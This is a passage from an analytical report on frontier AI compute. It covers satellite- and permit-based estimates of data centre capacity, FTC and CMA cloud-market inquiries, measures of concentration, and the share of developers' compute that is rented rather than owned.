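Much of the money in these contracts is for data centres that do not exist yet. Existing ones are large enough for outsiders to estimate their size from satellite images and public records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a public database of such estimates, which began with 13 American sites holding about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. It now covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46 per cent of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with an interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

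### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI finds most sites through news reports and company announcements, then looks for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, it found a large area of cleared land there and matched the buildings to Amazon's in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

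Most data centres need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the building plans and the facility's owner. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup capacity than their peak power. Utilities and grid operators also announce large new customers. The substations and gas turbines on a site limit how much power it can draw. But permits describe plans, which builders can exceed. According to the energy data company Cleanview, aerial photographs of Colossus 1 in Memphis at one point showed 35 gas turbines, when the original permit covered 15.

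Cooling equipment is often the best visible clue to power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

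The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, so it lies between 1 and the site's peak PUE. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost the same capacity at the industry's standard rates of 3 gallons per minute per "ton" of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton:

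144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

Getting from there to H100e takes more assumptions. Suppose the overhead is 1.1 and the building is full of TPUv7 chips, at 1,700 watts and 2.3 H100e each:

210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW of IT power

191 MW ÷ 1,700 W ≈ 113,000 chips

113,000 × 2.3 ≈ 260,000 H100e

If the same building held the average mix of Google's recent TPUs, at about 1,009 H100e per megawatt, it would contain 193,000 H100e, a quarter less. Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips a new building contains by assuming they are the ones its owner was buying in the previous quarter. Its site estimates therefore depend partly on its sales-based ownership estimates, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. The calculation is more reliable when a company discloses the number and type of chips.

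The cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, but it had tuned the model on those cases. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for the Omaha building means roughly 135 to 270 megawatts.

Misreading the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Outsiders can therefore check Epoch AI's arithmetic more easily than its identification of the equipment.

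### Four sites, layer by layer

In Epoch AI's database, "owner" means whoever owns the chips, and there is no field for the landowner, so this table's entries for land and operation are less certain than those for chips. "Latest" means Epoch AI's most recent estimate in autumn 2026.

| | Abilene, Texas | New Carlisle, Indiana | Colossus 1, Memphis | Colossus 2, Memphis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium's campus | Amazon, presumably | Former Electrolux factory; landowner unclear | SpaceXAI, for the original building |
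| Builder | Crusoe | Amazon | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI |
| Chip owner | Oracle | Amazon | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI |
| Operator | Probably Crusoe for the buildings, Oracle for the cloud | Amazon | Presumably SpaceXAI | Presumably SpaceXAI |
| User | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXAI, then Anthropic from mid-2026 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and others |
| IT power, end of 2025 | 206 MW | 626 MW | 340 MW | 239 MW |
| H100e, end of 2025 | 255,000 | 471,000 | 276,000 | 278,000 |
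| IT power, latest | 824 MW | 1,037 MW | 340 MW | 1,246 MW |
| H100e, latest | 1,019,000 | 818,000 | 276,000 | 1,475,000 |

### Abilene

The Abilene data centre is the flagship of OpenAI's Stargate plan. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, built it on land that the energy company Lancium was developing for large electricity users. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) describes it as running on Oracle's cloud platform. OpenAI is therefore a tenant there, although many people think of the site as OpenAI's own.

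The campus has eight similar buildings, and Crusoe reported 103 megawatts of IT power for each. With GB200 GPUs, at 2,090 watts and 2.53 H100e each, that is:

103 MW ÷ 2,090 W × 2.53 ≈ 125,000 H100e

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000 for the first building, based on a count of about 50,000 GPUs. Epoch AI also had six sources for total power per building, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts. It chose 147 megawatts, which is about 1.4 times the IT power, the usual ratio.

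The opening dates are harder to establish. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from the air on 24 March 2026, but a month later Oracle was reporting only 200 megawatts in operation, the capacity of the first two. Epoch AI therefore dates the opening of buildings 3 and 4 to late May. In September, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts.

The estimate includes the last two buildings, a quarter of the latest total, only because of a comparison. In March, Building 8 looked about as complete as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 had opened seven months later, in April, so it expected Building 8 to open by early November. Epoch AI's revised date for Building 3 makes the gap eight months, which would put Building 8's opening in late November instead.

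In a satellite picture, the site and its neighbour could also easily pass for one campus with one customer. OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but changed its mind, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe to take the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

### Project Rainier

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle covers 1,200 acres, and the utility Indiana Michigan Power worked with Amazon on its high-voltage connection. DataCenterNews reports that the campus will eventually draw 2.2 gigawatts. This figure is probably total power, since Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects 1,925 megawatts of IT power for early 2028.

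The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's site in Indiana, because Amazon cools the buildings with outside air and there are no fans to count. Epoch AI instead relies on permits, generators and roofs, and assumes that a building opens about five months after its roof is complete. By that method, seven buildings with 398 megawatts were running in the summer of 2025. At 871 watts per chip, they would have held about 457,000 Trainium2 chips. In October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 were running in Indiana, which puts the estimate less than 10 per cent below Amazon's figure.

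Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 700,000 chips, or 471,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. More than a third of that compute was in four buildings that Epoch AI counts as operational from 23 December. It chose that date because their roofs had been complete for over seven months and their generators looked finished. If the buildings had opened two weeks later, the year-end figure would have been 300,000 H100e.

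Project Rainier is also larger than this campus. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported in October that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. The Mississippi site, the one Epoch AI recognised from its buildings, had about 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* marks Anthropic's use of it as "speculative". Including it would raise Anthropic's visible Amazon compute by more than 40 per cent.

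### Colossus 1 and 2

In April 2024, xAI, as it was then, began converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site at 340 megawatts of IT power, or about 476 megawatts in total at a peak PUE of 1.4. This total is consistent with Cleanview's count of the power supply, which is roughly 200 megawatts from the remaining turbines and 300 megawatts from the grid.

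The company built Colossus 1 mainly for its own Grok models, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's capacity, which it described as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using the site by 1 June. A picture from 15 June showed no sign of this switch to contracted compute; Epoch AI found no major change since February apart from some solar panels next door.

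The change can also mislead people who use the database. In a chart of record-setting sites, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024 and February 2025, when xAI was using it. Anyone who used those entries to add up contracted compute by year would count the site as rented 21 months too early.

Satellite pictures helped refute a claim about the size of xAI's Colossus 2. xAI bought a warehouse for the site in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. Its founder, Elon Musk, later said that a gigawatt was in operation there, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling.

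Sources disagree about when Colossus 2 opened. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates its first 110,000 GPUs to October 2025, when the gas turbines looked connected, while *Spam и Gun Range*, from the Russian trade publication ServerNews, says it started in January 2026. If January is right, SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025 was 278,000 H100e (44 per cent) lower than Epoch AI estimates.

Colossus 2 has grown so quickly that Epoch AI's pages give different figures for its capacity. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, lists it at 946 megawatts and ranks New Carlisle first. A newer overview gives 1,246 megawatts and ranks Colossus 2 first.

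SpaceX reported a total of 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. Epoch AI's latest figures for the two Colossus sites add up to 1.59 gigawatts, 7 per cent less. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) describes SpaceX's figure as "nameplate" capacity. Epoch AI believes the figures in SpaceX's prospectus cover only the servers. If the 1.7 gigawatts does too, the equivalent IT power is about 1.94 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's total is 18 per cent lower.

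The size of Colossus 2 also depends on which buildings are counted as part of it. ServerNews reports that Musk is adding a former police and fire training ground and a former meat warehouse, both across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, with about 420,000 GPUs in total. Epoch AI normally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they have the same chip owner or operator.

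### An earlier count of supercomputers

Before the site database, the main public source was the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, from April 2025. It covered 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, which the researchers thought made up 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, doubling every 8 months, and the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold a year, doubling every 13 months.

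That shift was from governments and universities to companies. The study classified systems by owner, so it counted a Microsoft cluster that OpenAI rented as private, just like the one xAI ran for itself. A rise in private ownership is therefore compatible with any split between contracted and self-operated compute.

The study's largest system in March 2025 was Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips. Each of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's newer database has more than twice the compute that Colossus 1 has now. The compute of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is slightly faster than the earlier trend, but the newer data count whole campuses rather than individual systems. The main improvement for measuring contracted compute is that Epoch AI now records the owner and the user of the chips separately.

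### Users and missing sites

Pictures and permits can show that a site exists, how large it is to within a factor of about 1.4, and when it opens to within a few months. They rarely show who has contracted for its capacity. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites in its documentation and a user for 71, and labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Most of these names have to come from announcements, filings and press reports.

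A list of a data centre's users doesn't show how much of its compute each one uses. In August 2026, Epoch AI listed Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes AI coding software, as users of Colossus 2, but didn't give their shares. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, so Cursor's use changed from contracted to supplied by its parent company. According to ServerNews, Google and the start-up Reflection are also customers of SpaceXAI's data centres. If the 110,000 GPUs that Google agreed to rent are all Blackwells at Colossus 2, they make up about 19 per cent of its compute, but the other users' shares are unknown.

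The database also covers some kinds of site better than others. Epoch AI looks mainly for data centres that opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 megawatts. It accepts smaller ones outside the United States, but most of its sites are American, including 15 in Texas. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which makes sites there harder to recognise. Many smaller data centres could together hold a significant amount of compute.

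The bias towards dedicated sites matters most for the rented share. A campus for one developer attracts announcements and press coverage, but a developer that rents part of an ordinary cloud data centre may leave no public trace there. At the end of 2025, Abilene held 15 per cent of OpenAI's estimated compute and New Carlisle 40 per cent of Anthropic's, while the two Colossus sites held 87 per cent of SpaceXAI's. These four sites alone would put the contracted share of the three developers' compute at 57 per cent, whereas Epoch AI's estimates of all the compute they used put it at about 82 per cent, even without the small amount that SpaceXAI rented.

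## What regulators' inquiries and market shares show

The contracts behind a data centre show who uses its capacity, and competition authorities can order companies to hand them over. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) have both run long inquiries into cloud computing. The FTC's was entirely about AI, and the CMA's was partly about it. Neither inquiry set out to measure how much compute developers rent, but FTC staff confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic relied on cloud companies for all their large-scale compute. The CMA published market shares that are easy to mistake for shares of AI compute.

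### Inside three partnerships

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand information from companies without a specific law enforcement purpose. In January 2024, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Alphabet's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the agency's technology staff reported the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

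The orders covered every agreement behind each partnership, including term sheets and side letters. They also covered senior managers' documents since January 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access and the company's willingness to supply cloud services to others. FTC staff therefore saw terms that no outside analyst had seen. But the FTC did not ask how many chips a developer was using, or what share of a cloud company's fleet those chips made up. To protect trade secrets, the staff also anonymised much of what they published and blacked out the exact discounts.

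According to a footnote, OpenAI and Anthropic had "to date only used CSPs", or cloud service providers, to get compute on the scale needed to train and deploy their models. They could still have had small clusters of their own. Epoch AI estimates that the two developers had 593,000 H100e between them at the end of 2024, so practically all of that was contracted.

The report also lists how much the cloud companies invested and how much the developers promised to spend with them. These amounts come from press reports and company announcements, not from the documents the FTC collected.

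| Partnership | Invested in the developer | Developer's cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment linked to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff called this circular spending because much of the investment returns to the investor as cloud revenue. Anthropic reportedly committed to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. One cloud company had claimed publicly that its investment and cloud deal were separate, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked.

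The commitments are a poor measure of how much compute the developers used. Anthropic committed to pay Amazon at least $4 billion over five years, an average of $0.8 billion a year. According to leaked bills, it paid Amazon $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025, a yearly rate more than four times as high, so an estimate based on the minimum would have missed most of the compute.

Discounts cause a similar error. Some of those in the partnerships were much larger than certain advertised ones, and Google was already advertising about 56 per cent off some GPU machines for a three-year commitment. At that discount, a given bill buys 2.3 times as many chip-hours as it would at the list price:

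1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

Anyone who uses list prices to estimate the number of chips behind a developer's bill will therefore count far too few. FTC staff couldn't tell whether other large customers had negotiated discounts as big as the partners'.

An internal document also gives rare direct evidence on the hold-up theory, which predicts that suppliers risk little when they can easily move chips to another customer. One cloud company reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally. The company's name is redacted, so it isn't clear whether the company meant Nvidia GPUs or its own chips, which fewer customers can use.

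### Exclusivity and scarce chips

Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. Several of the partnerships restricted what a developer could do with rival cloud companies. At least one effectively prevented the developer from releasing a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Because of such a clause, cloud companies will probably run part of a developer's business on chips the developer doesn't control. Epoch AI finds this compute the hardest to attribute.

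OpenAI's exclusive arrangement has since loosened, as its use of Oracle's chips in Abilene shows. Moving between suppliers can still be slow. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after the two announced their partnership. A developer that leaves Amazon's Trainium chips also has to rewrite the software that interacts with them, because Amazon's software for Trainium doesn't work with other companies' chips.

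The documents show that cloud companies were already allocating their chips unevenly. One company wrote that scarce GPUs were "being disproportionately used by a few large customers" at steep discounts, which encouraged hoarding. In 2023, a cloud company said it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs in short bursts but couldn't commit to long contracts. Demand for rented AI chips was thus concentrated among a few buyers, which sellers' market shares can't show.

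Cloud companies also learned a lot about their customers. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the infrastructure that AI would need. Anthropic has said it worries that suppliers could learn about its plans from its orders, and this description suggests that the worry is well founded.

The staff report describes three partnerships as they stood in 2024, before most of the contracts that now matter were signed. Staff made no finding that anyone broke the law. Ferguson (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

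### The UK's cloud investigation

The British inquiry was broader, and AI was a small part of it. The communications regulator Ofcom began studying the cloud market in October 2022 and referred it to the CMA a year later, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2023). The CMA issued its final decision on 31 July 2025.

The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), a summary of that decision, divides cloud services into infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is raw processing, storage and networking, and platform as a service (PaaS), which adds tools for building and running applications. The shares below are for 2024 and cover the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, and the CMA published them only as ranges.

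| Supplier | IaaS | PaaS |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Others, such as Oracle and IBM | Each smaller than Google | Each smaller than Google |

The IaaS shares presumably leave out the dedicated clusters that frontier developers rent, because the CMA treats AI computing as a separate market. In January 2025, its *Summary of provisional decision* separated IaaS based on "accelerated compute" from IaaS based on ordinary processors. The CMA's *Glossary* defines accelerated compute as infrastructure with specialist computing power, such as GPUs, tailored for customers that develop or deploy foundation models. In its final decision, the CMA again found that customers couldn't substitute one kind for the other, and that a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, used the accelerated kind.

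A company's own use of its chips falls outside the market the CMA studied, which was for services that save customers from having to own hardware. The CMA's *Provisional decision report* assesses shares of supply by revenue, so chips that Google gives to DeepMind or that Meta uses for recommendations add nothing to either company's share. The CMA also looked at suppliers' capacity, but it did so to judge whether Microsoft and AWS were likely to keep their lead.

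The CMA concluded that competition was not working well. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years, and fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched supplier annually. One reason was egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out of a cloud. However, the CMA did not think that committed-spend agreements were harming competition, because rival suppliers could profitably compete against them. FTC staff were more worried about such commitments. The two views are compatible, since the FTC was looking at developers whose commitments came packaged with billions of dollars of investment.

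The CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating whether Microsoft and AWS had "strategic market status" in cloud services, a designation that would let the authority impose conduct rules on them. On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board decided not to prioritise those investigations, a decision that Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) calls a surprise. Microsoft and AWS instead agreed to change their egress fees and make their products work better with other clouds, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026). The commitments are non-binding, as Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* (2026) points out.

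The CMA also announced a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software, to start in May 2026. It will mainly examine how Microsoft licenses products such as Windows Server, so it is unlikely to reveal AI developers' compute contracts. By the time of the FTC's report, the CMA had closed separate reviews of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic as possible mergers.

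### Two measures of concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, differs considerably between chip ownership and cloud revenue. The chip figures start from Epoch AI's ownership estimates for the end of 2025, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned about 6.9 million H100e. The table assigns Amazon its 0.9 million H100e of Trainium2 and divides the rest in proportion to each company's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue.

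| Owner | Share of the world's AI chips | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 12% | 144 |
| Meta | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 6% | 36 |
| CoreWeave | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceXAI | 3% | 9 |
| Chinese companies and everyone else | 21.5% | Nearly 0, up to about 90 |

The HHI for chip ownership is therefore between about 1,250 and 1,350. The upper figure depends on the assumption that no remaining owner is bigger than CoreWeave. The split between Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is rough, but giving them equal shares would lower the HHI by only about 60 points.

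For cloud revenue, the CMA's ranges give only a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit for IaaS takes the bottom of each range and treats all other suppliers as tiny. The upper limit takes the top of each range and gives the remaining 10 per cent to a single company:

lowest: 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825

highest: 40² + 40² + 10² + 10² = 3,400

The same method gives an HHI of 525 to 1,800 for PaaS. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. On that scale, IaaS is highly concentrated even at the lower limit of its HHI range, while ownership of AI chips is only moderately concentrated.

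The IaaS figure is higher because of Microsoft and AWS, which contribute at least 1,800 points to it but only 433 to the chip figure. Their cloud businesses grew by selling ordinary computing to ordinary companies, which has little to do with who bought AI chips. Google narrows the gap because it has a quarter of the chips and no more than a tenth of IaaS revenue. Meta and SpaceXAI owned 14 or 15 per cent of the chips at the end of 2025, but used them internally and so earned no cloud revenue from them.

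The two figures also cover different places and dates, and the geography matters a good deal. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. OpenAI's reported cloud bill that year was $6.8 billion, or a little over £5 billion, about half the British total. One contract of that size would greatly change the shares in a national market, but most frontier compute is in American data centres and paid for by American companies.

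Resale further distorts revenue shares. A worldwide table of cloud revenue would count any chips that Microsoft rented from CoreWeave and resold in both companies' shares, while a table of chip ownership would count them once, as CoreWeave's.

Cloud market shares are therefore reasonable evidence about where a hospital or bank rents its servers, but they are nearly useless for estimating how much frontier compute is contracted out.

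### The case that supply is competitive

In a September 2024 policy brief, the European Commission warned that large digital companies with preferential access to compute might keep it from competitors or offer it only on exclusive terms. The Commission described this as a risk to monitor and did not find that it was happening. In November 2025, it opened investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which would place extra obligations on them.

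Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025) argues, by contrast, that suppliers of AI compute face growing competition and that intervention may be premature. AWS, the subject of several of these inquiries, commissioned the study. Copenhagen Economics says that AWS chose the question but did not determine the conclusions. The consultants used public information gathered between April and June 2025 and lacked the kind of documents available to the FTC and the CMA.

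They found more than 100 suppliers, including new ones such as CoreWeave and Lambda, several of which were more than doubling their revenue each year. They also cite a Google Cloud survey in which 93 per cent of AI developers and deployers used more than one source of compute. Adjusted for inflation, a unit of GPU processing speed cost 74 per cent less than in 2019, and rental prices for popular GPUs had fallen from a peak of $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024.

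A large number of suppliers is weak evidence of low concentration, because most of them may be tiny. The study itself cites an estimate that AWS, Microsoft and Google might have won nearly 96 per cent of new AI projects in the public cloud. If those three split that share equally and 97 other companies split the rest, the HHI would still be about 3,070. However, the estimate counts projects rather than compute, and a project can be anything from a chatbot to a frontier training run.

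The growth of new suppliers is better evidence, but CoreWeave, the largest of them, got 72 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, one of the companies it was expected to compete with.

The fall in prices may not have much to do with competition either. Copenhagen Economics reports that hardware performance per dollar improves by around 30 per cent a year. Over six years, that alone would cut the cost of a unit of computing by 79 per cent:

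1 − 1 ÷ 1.3⁶ ≈ 0.79

The price actually fell by 74 per cent. The two figures use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that suppliers were being forced to accept thinner margins. Rental prices have risen since the study. CoreWeave raised its prices by 37.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Neither the fall in prices in 2024 nor the later rise during a shortage proves whether the market is competitive.

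Copenhagen Economics also expected demand to shift from training new models to less demanding work, such as adapting and running existing ones, which more suppliers can handle. That shift had not happened at Anthropic by the first half of 2026, when training, research and internal use made up at least 66 per cent of its compute bill. Most of the study's evidence concerns the much larger group of companies that use AI models but don't train frontier ones. The consultants acknowledge that their evidence isn't detailed enough to separate kinds of work or buyer, and that they can't tell which suppliers are real substitutes for each other.

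Later events have, however, favoured their argument on one point. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for only about 43 per cent of the value of Anthropic's seven largest contracts with stated amounts. The rest is with Broadcom, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. This percentage is imprecise because some of the amounts are minimums and others are maximums. It also understates Google's influence, because the Broadcom leases are for chips that Google designed. Still, a developer that can sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars evidently has more than three companies to choose from, though a start-up that needs a few hundred GPUs for a month may not.

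### Rules that would have produced the numbers

Competition inquiries cover particular companies or markets once. A standing duty to report compute could show the split between rented and self-operated chips every year, and the United States came close to having one. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reporting on training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and on acquiring, developing or possessing a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast connections between its machines.

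Measured in 8-bit operations, the cluster threshold is about 50,000 H100s:

10²⁰ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500

It would be twice that in 16-bit operations, which developers also use for training. Either way, Abilene, New Carlisle and both Colossus sites were above it by the end of 2025. Cluster owners would have reported their clusters to officials, and developers would have reported their training runs. By matching the reports, officials could have worked out which of the largest clusters developers rented and which they owned. Smaller clusters would have gone unreported, including many that serve finished models to users.

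President Trump revoked the executive order that the proposal relied on on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule. Even if the rule had taken effect, the public might have learned little, because the Defense Production Act, which gave the bureau authority to collect the reports, protects confidential business information.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computation and energy they used to train each model, and to notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. Each record covers the training of one model rather than all the computation a developer uses, and developers don't have to state who owned the chips.

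A separate EU rule requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their owner, operator, capacity and energy use every year. This threshold is very low for AI, equivalent to about 240 GB200 GPUs. But the reported owner is the data centre's owner, who may be only a landlord. The category for companies that run their own data centres covers services to both customers and staff, so a site that a cloud company rents to a developer could look the same as one it keeps for its own lab. The Commission publishes only national totals, and the rule does not cover the largest frontier sites, which are in the United States.

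## How much was contracted out, and where the share is heading

No reporting duty is in force, so the split between rented and self-operated compute has to be worked out from estimates. Epoch AI has published totals for five frontier developers, but not the share of their combined compute that was contracted. The table sorts Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025 into three categories, in millions of H100e. The sorting and the percentages are this report's own, based on those medians.

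| Developer | Contracted | Parent-supplied | Self-operated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | – | – | 1.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | – | – | 1.19 |
| Google DeepMind | – | 1.58 | – | 1.58 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.09 | 0.91 | – | 1.00 |
| SpaceXAI | – | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **All five** | **3.02** | **2.49** | **0.64** | **6.15** |
| Share of total | 49% | 40% | 10% | |

About half of the five developers' compute was therefore contracted. SpaceXAI's chips count as self-operated because xAI was still an independent company at that date. SpaceXAI's total includes about 0.06 million H100e from cloud companies and smaller sites. If it rented all of that, the contracted share was 50 per cent.

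The same calculation for the end of 2024 gives 41 per cent, or 593,000 of 1.46 million H100e. The rise during 2025 may not be real, because Epoch AI's figure for DeepMind in 2024 is close to a guess. If DeepMind's compute was at the bottom of the range for that year, the share would already have been 47 per cent. Leaving out the labs inside Google and Meta avoids this problem. The contracted share of the other three developers' compute still rose, from 74 to 82 per cent, because OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than SpaceXAI.

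### How much the definition matters

The choice of what to count changes the result more than any likely error in the estimates.

| What is counted | Millions of H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted compute of all five developers | 3.02 of 6.15 | 49% |
| Contracted compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI only | 2.93 of 3.57 | 82% |
| Contracted and parent-supplied compute of all five | 5.51 of 6.15 | 90% |
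| The five developers' contracted compute, as a share of the world's operating compute | 3.02 of 16 | 19% |

The 82 per cent figure best describes how developers outside the hyperscalers get their compute, although it covers only three companies, and one of them accounts for all the compute that isn't contracted out. The 90 per cent figure treats Google and Meta as outside suppliers to their own labs. It suits readers who want to know how often a lab depends on someone else to decide who gets the chips.

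The 19 per cent excludes chips rented by thousands of other companies, so it is not the share of the world's AI compute that is rented. The figure rises to 25 per cent with a deployment lag of two quarters instead of one.

Other choices affect the share less. Including the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, at Epoch AI's high estimate, raises it from 49 to 53 per cent. Measuring in IT power instead of H100e gives about 51 per cent, if Meta's chips are about as efficient as OpenAI's.

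### How wrong the 49 per cent could be

Each input has a 90 per cent interval. The next table shows how the result changes when one input moves to either end of its interval and the others stay at their medians.

| Input | Interval (millions of H100e) | Contracted share at the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's compute | 1.01–2.55 | 54% | 43% |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.25–2.19 | 45% | 53% |
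| Anthropic's compute | 0.84–1.72 | 46% | 53% |
| Meta's own chips used by its lab | 0.53–1.52 | 52% | 45% |
| Meta's rented chips | 0–0.28 | 48% | 51% |
| SpaceXAI's compute | 0.59–0.79 | 50% | 48% |

DeepMind has the largest effect on the estimate, although it adds nothing to the contracted total. Learning how Google divides its own fleet would narrow the estimate more than another leak about OpenAI's cloud bill would.

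Moving every input at once, with the rented ones at one end and the rest at the other, gives the widest possible range:

lowest: (1.25 + 0.84 + 0) ÷ 6.95 ≈ 30%

highest: (2.19 + 1.72 + 0.28) ÷ 6.31 ≈ 66%

This range is much wider than a 90 per cent interval. Each input has only a 5 per cent chance of lying beyond a given end of its own interval. If the errors for the five developers are independent, the chance that all five inputs lie beyond the end that lowers the share is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. In practice some errors would offset others.

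Combining the errors by their squares, the usual method for independent errors, gives rough 90 per cent intervals. Contracted compute is about 3.0 million H100e, give or take 0.65 million, and the rest is 3.1 million, give or take 0.9 million. This puts the contracted share between about 40 and 58 per cent. The intervals are rough because the inputs aren't fully independent, since the estimates for Google and Meta rely on similar assumptions about deployment lag, and because Epoch AI chose several of the input ranges by judgement. It is safe to say that the contracted share was near half, but not that it was more than half.

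### Colossus 1 changes sides

The estimate describes one day, and a single contract can shift it. Anthropic's agreement of May 2026 to rent Colossus 1 moved about 276,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. With everything else as it was at the end of 2025, the contracted share goes up from 49 to 54 per cent:

(3.02 + 0.28) ÷ 6.15 ≈ 54%

For the three developers outside Google and Meta, it goes from 82 to 90 per cent. No chip was built or moved.

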